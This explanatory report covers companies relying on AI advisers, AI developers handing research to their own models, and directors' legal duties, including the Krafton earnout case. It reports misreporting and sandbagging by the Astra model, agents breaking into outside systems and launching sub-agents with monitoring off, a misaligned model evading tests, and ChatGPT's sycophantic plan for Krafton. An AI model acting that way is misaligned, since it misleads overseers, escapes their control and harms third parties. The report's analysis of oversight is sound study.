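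How people use AI seems to affect both the quality of their work and the skills they gain. Randazzo and co-authors (2025) studied management consultants. Those who worked with AI throughout, questioning its output and checking the results, learned new skills in using AI. Those who gave it only selected tasks and kept the judgement for themselves became better at their own field. A third group handed over both the analysis and the evaluation. They finished quickly, but their work lacked depth and they gained neither kind of skill. Some of these differences may be due to the kind of people who chose each approach.

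None of these studies tested whether people become worse at judging acquisitions, and the trial with fractions may have partly measured frustration at losing the assistant. Chin and colleagues also argue that losing a skill can be harmless. Most people today can't light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but with matches they are better at lighting fires than their ancestors were. The same could be true of a company whose analysts can no longer build a valuation by hand.

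If an AI adviser's aims differ from the company's, staff may have lost the skill they need to notice. Replacing that skill may also take longer than it seems. The payments company Klarna let AI take over much of its customer service in 2024 and cut its workforce. It resumed hiring after service suffered, and its chief executive conceded that it had gone too far. Klarna could recognise the problem from its customers' experience and hire people who already knew how to do the work. A company that stops training people to judge its own strategy may get no such warning, and it will find few outsiders who know the business.

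A company could buy a second AI system to check its AI adviser. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues expect this because AI systems may produce work and records that people can't supervise on their own. The company would then also depend on the second system's aims.

### Whether it has already happened

A misaligned adviser has steered at least one company wrong, in a broad sense. A researcher at OpenAI used Astra, the company's own model, for a project on whether models sabotage work. The project made no progress for days because Astra was reporting false obstacles, and it moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

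None of the cases described here contradicts the narrower claim that no company is known to have made a bad strategic decision because its adviser had different aims. The most serious recent incidents involved AI agents that took actions rather than gave advice. Engadget lists break-ins by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face and Australia's public health insurance system, among others. A break-in leaves technical traces and a victim with reason to investigate, but a company that follows bad advice made the decision itself and may not suspect the adviser.

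How much the lack of known cases proves depends on how likely a case is to become public. If that chance were 5% and ten companies had been misled in this way, the probability of hearing about none of them would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a hundred had been misled, it would be only 0.6%. On that assumption, the lack of known cases is good evidence that such cases are not common, but weak evidence that there are none.

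The real chance may be lower than 5%, because the company would first have to discover the cause and then admit it. Admitting a €300 million mistake is harder than acknowledging a risk, and 32% of the world's 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risks in the public documents searched for *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment.

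Such a case would probably look like ordinary work to people inside the company. Suppose the adviser writes sixty pages on buying a Brazilian manufacturer and four on using a distributor instead, explaining that reliable data on distributors is unavailable. The analyst who would have known where to find that data left two years ago. A director asks for more, and the adviser apologises and adds two pages. Every statement in the paper is accurate, and the board approves the purchase. When the purchase disappoints five years later, the company blames the exchange rate, which may be the actual cause.

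OpenAI identified Astra's problem because it could run matched tasks many times and compare the results. The coffee machine maker could only look for gaps that keep favouring the same side, such as buying over waiting. If each gap were equally likely to favour either side, all five would favour the same side by chance about one time in sixteen. At two acquisitions a year, the company would need two and a half years to collect even five gaps.

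## How AI companies hand research decisions to their own models

AI developers can learn about their models' habits much faster than the coffee machine maker can, because they use the models for thousands of tasks a day. They have also handed more work to AI than other companies have, including much of the development of the next models. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, published by Apollo Research in November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues divide this handover into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions.

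Doing the work includes writing code, preparing training data and running experiments. Reviewing means watching agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their plans and results. Deciding means setting direction and authorising. Setting direction is choosing the research questions and the experiments. Authorising is approving steps that would be very harmful or hard to reverse if wrong, such as starting a costly training run, releasing a model or relaxing the monitoring of agents.

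At the coffee machine maker, the analyst who values the Brazilian manufacturer does the work, and the colleague who checks the valuation reviews it. Whoever suggested Brazil set the direction, and the board authorises the purchase.

### How much of the work agents do

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic measured this on a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is level 4, at which the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. For example, Claude leads a task if a researcher asks it to find out why a training run is slow and then approves its fix. The 26% figure therefore doesn't mean that Claude runs a quarter of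 the research programme.

At level 5, the AI would also find the problem itself and put the solution into use without human involvement. Anthropic found no area of its research where this happens. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above.

Anthropic based these estimates on internal work records, including Slack messages. No standard method exists for making such estimates, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. The average also doesn't show how the AI-led work is distributed. Claude might lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or all the tasks in about a quarter of the projects. In the second case, people would already be only supervising in some lines of research, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies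 to report any line in which AI leads every task.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. The figure had been below 1 before June, and it was 5.7 by November. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 5.7 means about 46 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the total includes agents started by other agents. The total measures effort rather than results, because an agent that fails for eight hours counts as much as one that succeeds. Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August has the same limitation.

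Success rates are more informative. In November, OpenAI published an update, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, which estimated that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The rates varied widely by type of work:

| Research task | Share agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
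| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

The Russian technology site iXBT reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can also contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

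METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026 to examine whether all this speeds up research. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by helping researchers rather than by working alone. This is the most extensive outside assessment so far, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that most of the decisive evidence was redacted.

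### How little of it people review

Each week, people at Anthropic review only about 50 of the agent records that its monitors flag. OpenAI passed between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' records to people, according to the Handoff report's reading of the company's figures. Whether this amount of human review is enough depends on how reliably the monitors pick out the worst cases.

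One Anthropic monitor checks every action on the company's most-used internal platform before the agent takes it. In August this monitor assessed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. Another monitor examines the records afterwards and produces the flags.

Companies have tested the monitors by planting problems for them to find, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic did not extensively evaluate its human review or the AI summaries that reviewers work from, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Monitoring also has gaps. For example, OpenAI's agents have sometimes launched other agents with monitoring switched off.

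People are also slow compared with agents. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, the review would take almost two years. They could presumably work faster in an emergency, but Pistillo and colleagues doubt that this would be enough in a severe one.

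Sometimes nobody needs to read the work that AI agents produce. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents produced 130 billion tokens, which Pistillo and colleagues equate to roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading. A computer could verify the finished proof regardless of how the agents had found it, but there was no similar way to verify that this problem was the best use of the agents.

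### Who decides

People still make the major go/no-go decisions at these companies. Pistillo and colleagues describe decision-making as the part of research that has been handed over least, with chief executives, chief scientists, safety officers and committees still giving consequential approvals. OpenAI states that people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

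The Handoff report's summary infers from the 26% figure that companies increasingly hand over safety assessments and deployment decisions. The figure doesn't support this claim, because a person still approves the output when Claude "leads". The body of the report also contradicts the claim.

AI is closer to setting the direction of research than to authorising it. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people contributed little beyond the overall direction. Anthropic also tested research judgement by comparing models' suggestions for the next step with a human researcher's choices, and the models did better 64% of the time. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* points out that the company had picked the 129 moments because the human's choice left room for improvement, so the result may overstate how well the models'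 judgement compares with a researcher's in general.

OpenAI asked specialists where the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come from. Those working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas, iXBT reports. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another thought he was still better than Codex at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure how long that would last.

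AI may effectively control a decision even when people have to approve it. Pistillo and colleagues cite Aghion and Tirole's 1997 work in economics, which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over what happens. People who approve proposals tend to accept the recommendations of those who prepared them. AI agents already generate test cases for new models and summarise the results, so a safety committee may vote on a release after reading mostly what AI selected for it. A company board has the same problem when it relies on an AI-written paper. Anthropic is considering requiring people to review and approve certain decisions, but it hasn't yet said which ones.

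### Why the remaining human steps come under pressure

By Amdahl's law, human steps take up a larger share of the total time as the agents work faster. Anthropic has run into this with code. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers deliver eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though it admits this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. Human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

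Anthropic also found that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. If nobody had to respond, a session could finish in a fifth of the time, so a manager may see each approval as a major delay. Researchers partly get around this by running sessions side by side. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16. This keeps researchers busy while individual sessions wait, but leaves them less time to think about each one.

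Removing people would not necessarily speed up research fivefold, because experiments also need chips. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that a company employing all the world's most brilliant people, but with a hundredth of the computing power, would probably make less progress than AI companies make today. If a company's chips are already fully occupied, agents that no longer need approval will still have to wait for chips. In that case, the company could keep careful human approval of its largest experiments without slowing research much.

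This makes it hard to predict when people will leave the process altogether. The Handoff report states, partly on the basis of OpenAI's plans, that AI companies expect this to happen between 2027 and 2028. But OpenAI's stated aim is to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that would still work under human supervision.

### How a flaw could pass to the next model

When an ordinary company relies on an AI model with the wrong aims, the harm is mostly limited to the decisions the model influences, but at an AI developer the model may also influence the model that replaces it. Pistillo and colleagues call the result a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned agent helps to train a new model and passes on its aims, for example by tampering with the training data, and it sabotages the tests that would have revealed the problem. The company then gives the new model more work and freedom because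 it is more capable, and the process repeats.

This can happen without the agent intending it. AI systems already generate training data and some of the scores used to teach a new model which answers are good. If an older model tends to leave obstacles out of its reports and gives higher scores to reports that do the same, the new model would learn the habit.

Let p be the chance that the current model has a serious hidden flaw. Let c be the chance that a flawed model's successor is also flawed, and m the chance that a sound model's successor is. The chance that the next model is flawed is

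pc + (1 − p)m.

Suppose the first model has a 5% chance of being flawed, and m, the chance that a sound model's successor is flawed, is also 5%. If a flawed model has no influence on its successor, then c, the chance that a flawed model's successor is flawed, is 5% too, and the risk stays at 5% in every generation. If c is 90%, the risk rises to about 9% in the second generation and 19% in the fifth, and eventually levels off at about 33%. Better training would lower m, but to lower c the company would also need ways of detecting flaws that don't rely on the flawed model.

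These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Some evidence suggests that c could be high. Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned model called Hacker-Opus, and standard tests failed to distinguish it from models in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without disclosing it, and a company would use that research to find ways to stop a flaw from spreading. But OpenAI's staff noticed Astra's behaviour, and people still supply most of the main ideas for new models. The cycle also requires several things to go wrong together, and no model is known to have deliberately passed its aims to a successor.

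### Slowing down on purpose

AI companies have occasionally chosen to slow down. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn from scored attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. OpenAI concludes that researchers found other uses for the chips. The restriction mainly moved their work to other models, though that may still have been worthwhile if Astra was the dangerous one.

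Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to areas such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues.

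Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay may erase much of Anthropic's lead and hardly affect when someone develops dangerous AI, since smaller experiments and rivals' work continue.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment. It gives the company two weeks to find a flaw before the model can influence its successor in this way. The cost is probably small, because researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. Suppose they work at 2 times the normal speed with the old model and 2.2 times with the new one. The wait then costs them

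14 × (2.2 − 2) ÷ 2.2 ≈ 1.3 days

of work at the new speed. If a new model made research five times as fast, the same wait would cost more than eight days, so the rule would be hardest to keep when the model was most powerful.

The rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify either measure, because nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see when training starts. The post also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October securities filing. The filing makes the delay more credible, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but it makes November's announcement less of a new commitment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to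 give independent evaluators access to the company's internal data and systems, which could answer part of the objection.

Within hours of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Unlike Anthropic's delay, which restrains only Anthropic, such limits could restrain every company that accepted them. But companies would have to agree on how to measure the gap between AI and people and who could stop a company that exceeded the limit. Amodei wants legislation because he doesn't expect voluntary measures to bind everyone. His proposals include risk assessments before a company trains a model and before it uses one internally. Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's broader strategy in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that by racing to build the most advanced AI to set an example, Anthropic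 encourages others to race too.

### How far this applies to ordinary companies

Few other companies use AI this heavily, or make so many choices that waiting for people slows them down much. Even within OpenAI, the research staff moved first. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that its legal, finance and recruiting teams didn't begin using Codex for most of their AI work until around April 2026, but then made the change much faster than the researchers had. By June, the median lawyer was generating 13 times as much text with AI as in November 2025, compared with 56 times as much for researchers. This suggests that office work elsewhere could change quickly once it starts. But these employees work for the company that makes the tool, and generating more text with AI doesn't necessarily mean letting it make decisions.

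AI research is also easier to measure than corporate strategy. OpenAI can estimate that agents complete 46% of certain tasks because it gives them many such tasks and can often tell whether they succeeded. The coffee machine maker buys two companies a year and waits years to see how each acquisition turns out. It could count how many board papers AI wrote, but it couldn't calculate a meaningful success rate for AI-led acquisitions. AI developers face a similar difficulty with their own largest decisions, such as which kind of model to build next, and people still make those decisions.

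The coffee machine maker doesn't train its adviser's successor, but a flaw in the adviser could still outlast it. If AI companies rely on their models to build new ones, an inherited flaw would reach every customer who rents the new model. A flaw could also pass to a new model through the coffee machine maker's own files. Suppose the adviser overvalues acquisition targets for five years, and the company then switches to another supplier and gives the new model the old board papers to show how it values businesses. The new model may treat the inflated valuations as normal, and a director who compares its figures with the old ones will then find that they agree.

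## Who is legally responsible for a decision taken on AI advice

An AI system is not a legal person and owns nothing, so legal responsibility for a decision taken on its advice falls on the company, the people who run it and occasionally the supplier. A dispute over the game publisher Krafton's takeover of a studio shows how a court deals with a strategic decision that a chatbot helped to plan.

### Krafton and the "No-Deal" plan

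The facts come from *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), the opinion that Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery issued on 16 March 2026. In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean company, bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also promised an earnout, an extra payment of up to $250 million that depended on the studio's later revenue. If R is revenue in millions of dollars over the studio's best four consecutive quarters, the earnout was

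3.12 × (R − 69.8) million dollars,

so it reached the limit at revenue of about $150 million. Between those two points, every extra dollar the studio earned cost Krafton $3.12, which gave Krafton a reason to delay new games. The sellers had protection against this. The contract left the two founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and the studio's chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of operations, including launches. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct such as fraud.

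The studio planned to release an early version of *Subnautica 2* in August 2025. Krafton's finance team forecast an earnout of $191.8 million, about twice what Krafton thought the whole studio was worth. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the acquisition and was afraid of looking like a "pushover". He began to consider firing the three executives.

On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that Krafton would probably still owe the earnout if it fired them, and might face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. The contract supported her on the earnout, because even if all three had resigned, the formula would have reduced it by only about $9 million.

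Kim then consulted ChatGPT, and its response also described the earnout as "difficult to cancel". He followed its suggestion to set up a task force, called Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked what to do if the negotiations failed, and ChatGPT generated a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario". Will found that Krafton followed most of its recommendations over the next month.

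| ChatGPT's advice | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Present the dispute as a matter of quality and fans' trust | Posted a message to fans on the studio's websites, falsely stating that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the new game |
| Lock down publishing rights and access to the code | Locked the studio out of publishing on Steam, the main online shop for its games |
| Prepare material for a legal defence | Sent the founders a formal letter of demands and collected evidence of Cleveland's film projects |

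On 27 June Krafton's head of strategy, Richard Yoon, told Kim that it might be easier "to just do a takeover". Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton sent all three executives termination letters. The only reason given was that they planned to release the game too early.

Once the sellers sued, Krafton dropped that reason and argued instead that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three executives had downloaded large amounts of company data. Will found that Krafton had long known about the founders' smaller roles and accepted them, and that the executives had downloaded the data to protect the studio's work. She ruled that Krafton had broken the contract by firing the executives and by taking control of the studio. She gave Gill his job back, with authority over the launch, and extended the earnout period by the 258 days between his dismissal and her ruling.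 The new deadline was 15 September 2026, which the sellers could extend by another six months.

Will left damages for a second phase, which never took place. Within days of the ruling, the sellers' lawyers accused Krafton of defying it by announcing a May release without Gill's approval, according to the video game news site VGC. Krafton denied this. Inven Global's *KRAFTON Resolves Management Dispute with 'Subnautica' Developer Unknown Worlds* reports that the sellers withdrew the lawsuit on 30 June after a settlement for an undisclosed amount. Krafton agreed to pay bonuses to all the studio's staff, and Gill stepped down again, according to The Next Web's *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses* (2026).

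### What went wrong at Krafton

Opacity did not cause Krafton's mistake, because Kim could read the whole plan and see, without knowing how ChatGPT had produced it, that it involved taking control of a studio whose independence Krafton had guaranteed. Park had warned him against firing the executives, and ChatGPT's answer was that the earnout would be hard to cancel, but he kept asking until he had a plan for what he wanted to do. Writing that plan looks like sycophancy on ChatGPT's part, though a human consultant might also have written one for a client who insisted.

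The case is also weaker evidence of ChatGPT's influence than it first appears. Kim was considering the dismissals before he consulted it, and the part of the plan that Will quotes does not recommend them. Yoon had circulated a draft message to fans on 4 June, apparently before ChatGPT wrote the plan. ChatGPT is more likely to have contributed the lockout from Steam, since that appears in the plan and became part of the breach. But executives who wanted to stop a launch might well have thought of it themselves.

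ChatGPT's involvement did not change who was responsible. Krafton had broken a contract it signed, so it would also have lost if Kim had written the plan himself. The lawsuit was about that contract, so Will did not have to decide whether Kim had failed in his duties to Krafton's shareholders, which is the question most directors would worry about after a bad decision.

### AI conversations as evidence

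ChatGPT did affect what the sellers could prove, because Will cited its plan among the evidence that Krafton wanted to avoid the earnout and was inventing reasons for the dismissals. An executive's questions to a chatbot can reveal what he was trying to achieve, which board minutes seldom do.

Conversations with a lawyer to obtain legal advice are normally privileged, so the other side in a lawsuit can't demand to see them. The law firm Sidley explains in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* that Kim's exchanges with ChatGPT were not privileged because he had not gone through a lawyer. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger write more cautiously in *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* that conversations with AI may not be privileged and that this area of law is developing quickly. They add that the Krafton opinion sets no new legal standard for using AI.

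Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant chats, including the one in which ChatGPT said the earnout would be hard to cancel. The court knew about that answer because he had complained about it to Park on Slack. He wrote that ChatGPT "starts to answer" this way, which suggests that earlier answers had been more encouraging, but nobody can now check. Dhanawade and colleagues warn that deleting such records may worsen a company's position.

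These records can help careful directors as well as expose careless ones. If the coffee machine maker's director asked about the Brazilian purchase first in neutral terms and then in sceptical ones, the log would be evidence that she had tested the advice. But an executive who expects opposing lawyers to read his chats may stop asking an AI system for the strongest objections to his plan, because its answer could later look like a warning he ignored. He might also use a private account, which would make it harder for his own board to find out what had influenced him.

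### What directors owe the company

Suppose the coffee machine maker were incorporated in Delaware, as most large American companies are. Its board buys the Brazilian manufacturer on an AI system's recommendation, the company loses €300 million, and a shareholder sues the directors.

Directors owe the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first or act in bad faith. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in what they believed to be the company's interest. Unless a shareholder overcomes that presumption, the court won't ask whether the decision was wise. In *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, Langenbucher (2024) explains that the rule leaves room for experience and intuition, since directors often have little time and can't know everything. Directors must inform themselves reasonably,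 but they don't have to collect all the available information.

The best-known case in which directors failed to inform themselves before a decision is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (Delaware Supreme Court, 1985). The board of Trans Union, a company that leased railway wagons, approved its sale for $55 a share after a two-hour meeting. The chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, presented the deal orally for about 20 minutes. The directors had no written valuation and had not read the merger agreement. Although $55 was far above the market price, the court held that the directors had been grossly negligent because they had not found out how Van Gorkom arrived at that figure or what the company was worth.

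The directors argued that they had relied on their own officers, as Delaware law allows. The court replied that the law protects good-faith reliance but not blind reliance. Van Gorkom had not read the agreement either, so the directors had little reason to rely on what he knew about it. A finance director who presents a chatbot's valuation of the Brazilian manufacturer without knowing where the figures came from would be in a similar position.

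Directors today run less financial risk than Trans Union's did. Delaware soon allowed companies to adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. If the coffee machine maker had such a clause, directors who had honestly but carelessly trusted the AI would probably pay no damages. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* asks whether directors would be personally liable if a strategy devised by an AI system they couldn't understand bankrupted their company, and points out that even a successful defence could be expensive. Companies commonly cover or insure against such costs, however, so the greater risk to directors may be to their reputations.

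### Whether an AI system can be an expert

Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on "any other person" if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

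An article on Mondaq, a website that republishes legal commentary, argues that AI doesn't fit this rule because it is not a person who can exercise professional judgement or take legal responsibility. On this view, the board has to rely on the people who use the AI system and validate its output. "Person" here includes more than human beings, since boards routinely rely on consulting firms, but a firm is a legal entity that can sign contracts and be sued, and an AI model is not.

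A board would have difficulty arguing that it relied on the model's supplier, even though the supplier is a legal person, because the supplier did not study the Brazilian manufacturer or offer an opinion on it. Suppliers also commonly state in their terms that customers should not treat a model's output as professional advice.

Langenbucher considers two ways of fitting AI into the existing law. If it is a technical tool like a spreadsheet, the directors are responsible for the decision and must make sure that the tool meets the market's standard and that people use it properly. If it resembles an expert, they can take its advice much as they would a banker's. She finds both comparisons inadequate because the law assumes that directors can question their advisers and understand the answers. With an opaque system, they may not learn which factors mattered or how likely the forecast is to be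 wrong. She writes that directors cannot have a real conversation with such a system, even if a language model makes it seem that they can.

A language model's answers may not describe what produced its recommendation, even if a board can ask it more questions than any banker would have the patience to answer. Bankers rationalise their advice too, but a board can at least check their qualifications.

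Even if a court accepted that an AI system could be a "person", the board would still need to reasonably believe that the system was competent to recommend this acquisition. A venture fund that had tested a model on hundreds of start-ups might be able to show such competence for early screening. The coffee machine maker could show that its model forecasts well in general, but nobody has validated it on acquisitions like the Brazilian one.

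In practice, the question may rarely arise, because AI advice usually reaches a board in a paper written by the company's own staff. The directors can then rely on the finance director, who is an officer, since section 141(e) doesn't require an officer's report to come from an outside expert. This gives the board a legal reason to have a person vouch for the advice. But the protection could also cover directors who are given a chatbot's estimate as the finance department's figure and don't know that nobody checked it. They would lose that protection only if they had reason to be suspicious or, like Trans Union's board, made no serious attempt to find out what the report was based on.

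*AI In The C-Suite* (2026) argues that the law on directors' duties must adapt to directors' reliance on AI, partly because AI lacks the emotions and biases that can cloud human judgement. This reason is weak, since models have measurable biases of their own and some tend to agree with the user. A better argument for reform is that the present rule assumes a human adviser, so directors can't tell how a court would apply it to AI advice.

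Others worry that the existing law is too lenient. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that courts should defer to directors only when AI assists human judgement instead of replacing it. Otherwise, they warn, the business judgment rule could protect directors who have abandoned their role. The principle is attractive but hard to apply. A board that discusses an AI-written paper for an hour and then approves it may have exercised its own judgement or just accepted the paper's conclusions, and the minutes could look the same in both cases. Experiments on deference suggest that even the directors may not know whether they exercised their own judgement.

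Delaware law requires every director to be a natural person, so a Delaware company couldn't give an AI system a vote on its board or on a board committee, since those committees consist of directors. An AI system could have a vote on a committee of managers, as long as the board still directed the company's business.

### Overseeing AI across the company

Directors must also oversee the company between major decisions. The leading Delaware case on this duty is *Caremark* (1996). Directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. Either failure counts as disloyalty, so a charter clause shielding directors from damages doesn't protect them.

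A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) argues that this duty requires directors to make a good-faith effort to design, validate and supervise AI monitoring systems with their opacity in mind, but not to understand how a machine-learning model works internally. The standard is sensible because directors can meet it. If the coffee machine maker used AI to detect fraud, its board could ask how many planted frauds the system had caught without asking how it recognised them.

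Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, reported in May that no Delaware court had yet decided a *Caremark* claim about AI risk. They expect courts to apply the established principles, but note that opaque systems make it harder for a company to monitor itself and to work out why a model behaved as it did. Shareholders rarely win such claims because they must prove bad faith, not just poor oversight. A board that never asked where the company used AI would be more exposed than one that asked and received a misleading answer.

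### Whether ignoring AI could be a breach

The duty to be informed could eventually require boards to use AI. Langenbucher gives the example of a board deciding whether to list its company on the stock market. The board could predict the share price with a traditional statistical model, or with AI that finds patterns in far more data and often predicts much better. If such AI becomes standard in the market, a board that doesn't use it may be neglecting an important source of information.

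Courts have reasoned this way about other technologies. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm that a radio weather report would have warned them about. An American appeals court held the owners responsible for not having working radios, even though many other tugs had none. The judge, Learned Hand, wrote that a whole industry might have been too slow to adopt a useful device.

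The comparison has limits. That case was about ordinary negligence, while a Delaware shareholder has to show gross negligence. A radio report of a storm was also clearly relevant and easy to act on. Langenbucher points out that an AI forecast may rest on coincidental patterns or miss a new development, and she cites research in which people working with AI made worse decisions than the AI alone. So a court could hardly assume that consulting AI would have improved the board's decision. A duty to use AI seems more likely to develop first for routine checks, such as searching a seller's documents for lawsuits, where a company can measure what the system finds.

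Even if directors had a duty to consult AI, they would not have to follow its advice. A director who thinks the model is probably right may still vote against the Brazilian purchase, because a failure would cost far more than a success would gain. The business judgment rule allows this, and it would also allow a colleague with different estimates to vote in favour, provided that both had informed themselves.

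Directors may feel safer following AI advice than rejecting it. If a decision turns out badly, a shareholder's lawyer can use a rejected recommendation against the board, whereas the board can cite a recommendation it followed as evidence of preparation. Under Delaware's rules this difference should rarely decide a case, but a nervous director might still follow the advice to avoid the risk. A director who overrides the advice is probably best protected by a short note, written at the time, of what she knew that wasn't included in the model's data.

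### Germany's plausibility check

German law is stricter on directors than Delaware law. According to Langenbucher, it also has a business judgment rule, which protects a director who could reasonably believe he was acting on an informed basis and in the company's interest. But German directors have to prove this themselves, whereas Delaware courts presume it, and German courts set a very high standard for how much information directors must collect. Some scholars complain that this undermines the rule.

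Germany's highest civil court has also held that directors must check whether an expert's opinion is plausible. The case concerned a company that had raised capital unlawfully. A lawyer on its supervisory board, which oversees the executives, had suggested the method, and his law firm had worked on it. The executives argued that they had relied on him and the firm in good faith, but the court rejected this defence. Langenbucher describes this check as comparing the advice with the directors' own market knowledge, experience and possibly intuition.

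A plausibility check does not require full understanding. The coffee machine maker's directors could compare the predicted growth of the Brazilian market with trade data, and ask their engineers whether the promised savings on parts are realistic. They would not have to repeat the valuation or trace the model's calculations. If they had kept a record of these checks, they could also use it as evidence in a German court.

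The check works less well against a fluent adviser, whose advice can seem plausible whether or not it is right. Langenbucher argues more broadly that both legal systems assume directors can engage with the advice they receive. German courts state this assumption explicitly, so an opaque adviser would probably cause problems there sooner.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people need to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. Companies that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

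None of this requires the overseer to know exactly how a system reached a particular answer. A developer could meet the requirement by providing clear information about the system's error rates and the situations in which it fails, which is more than most executives receive when they get strategic advice from a chatbot.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

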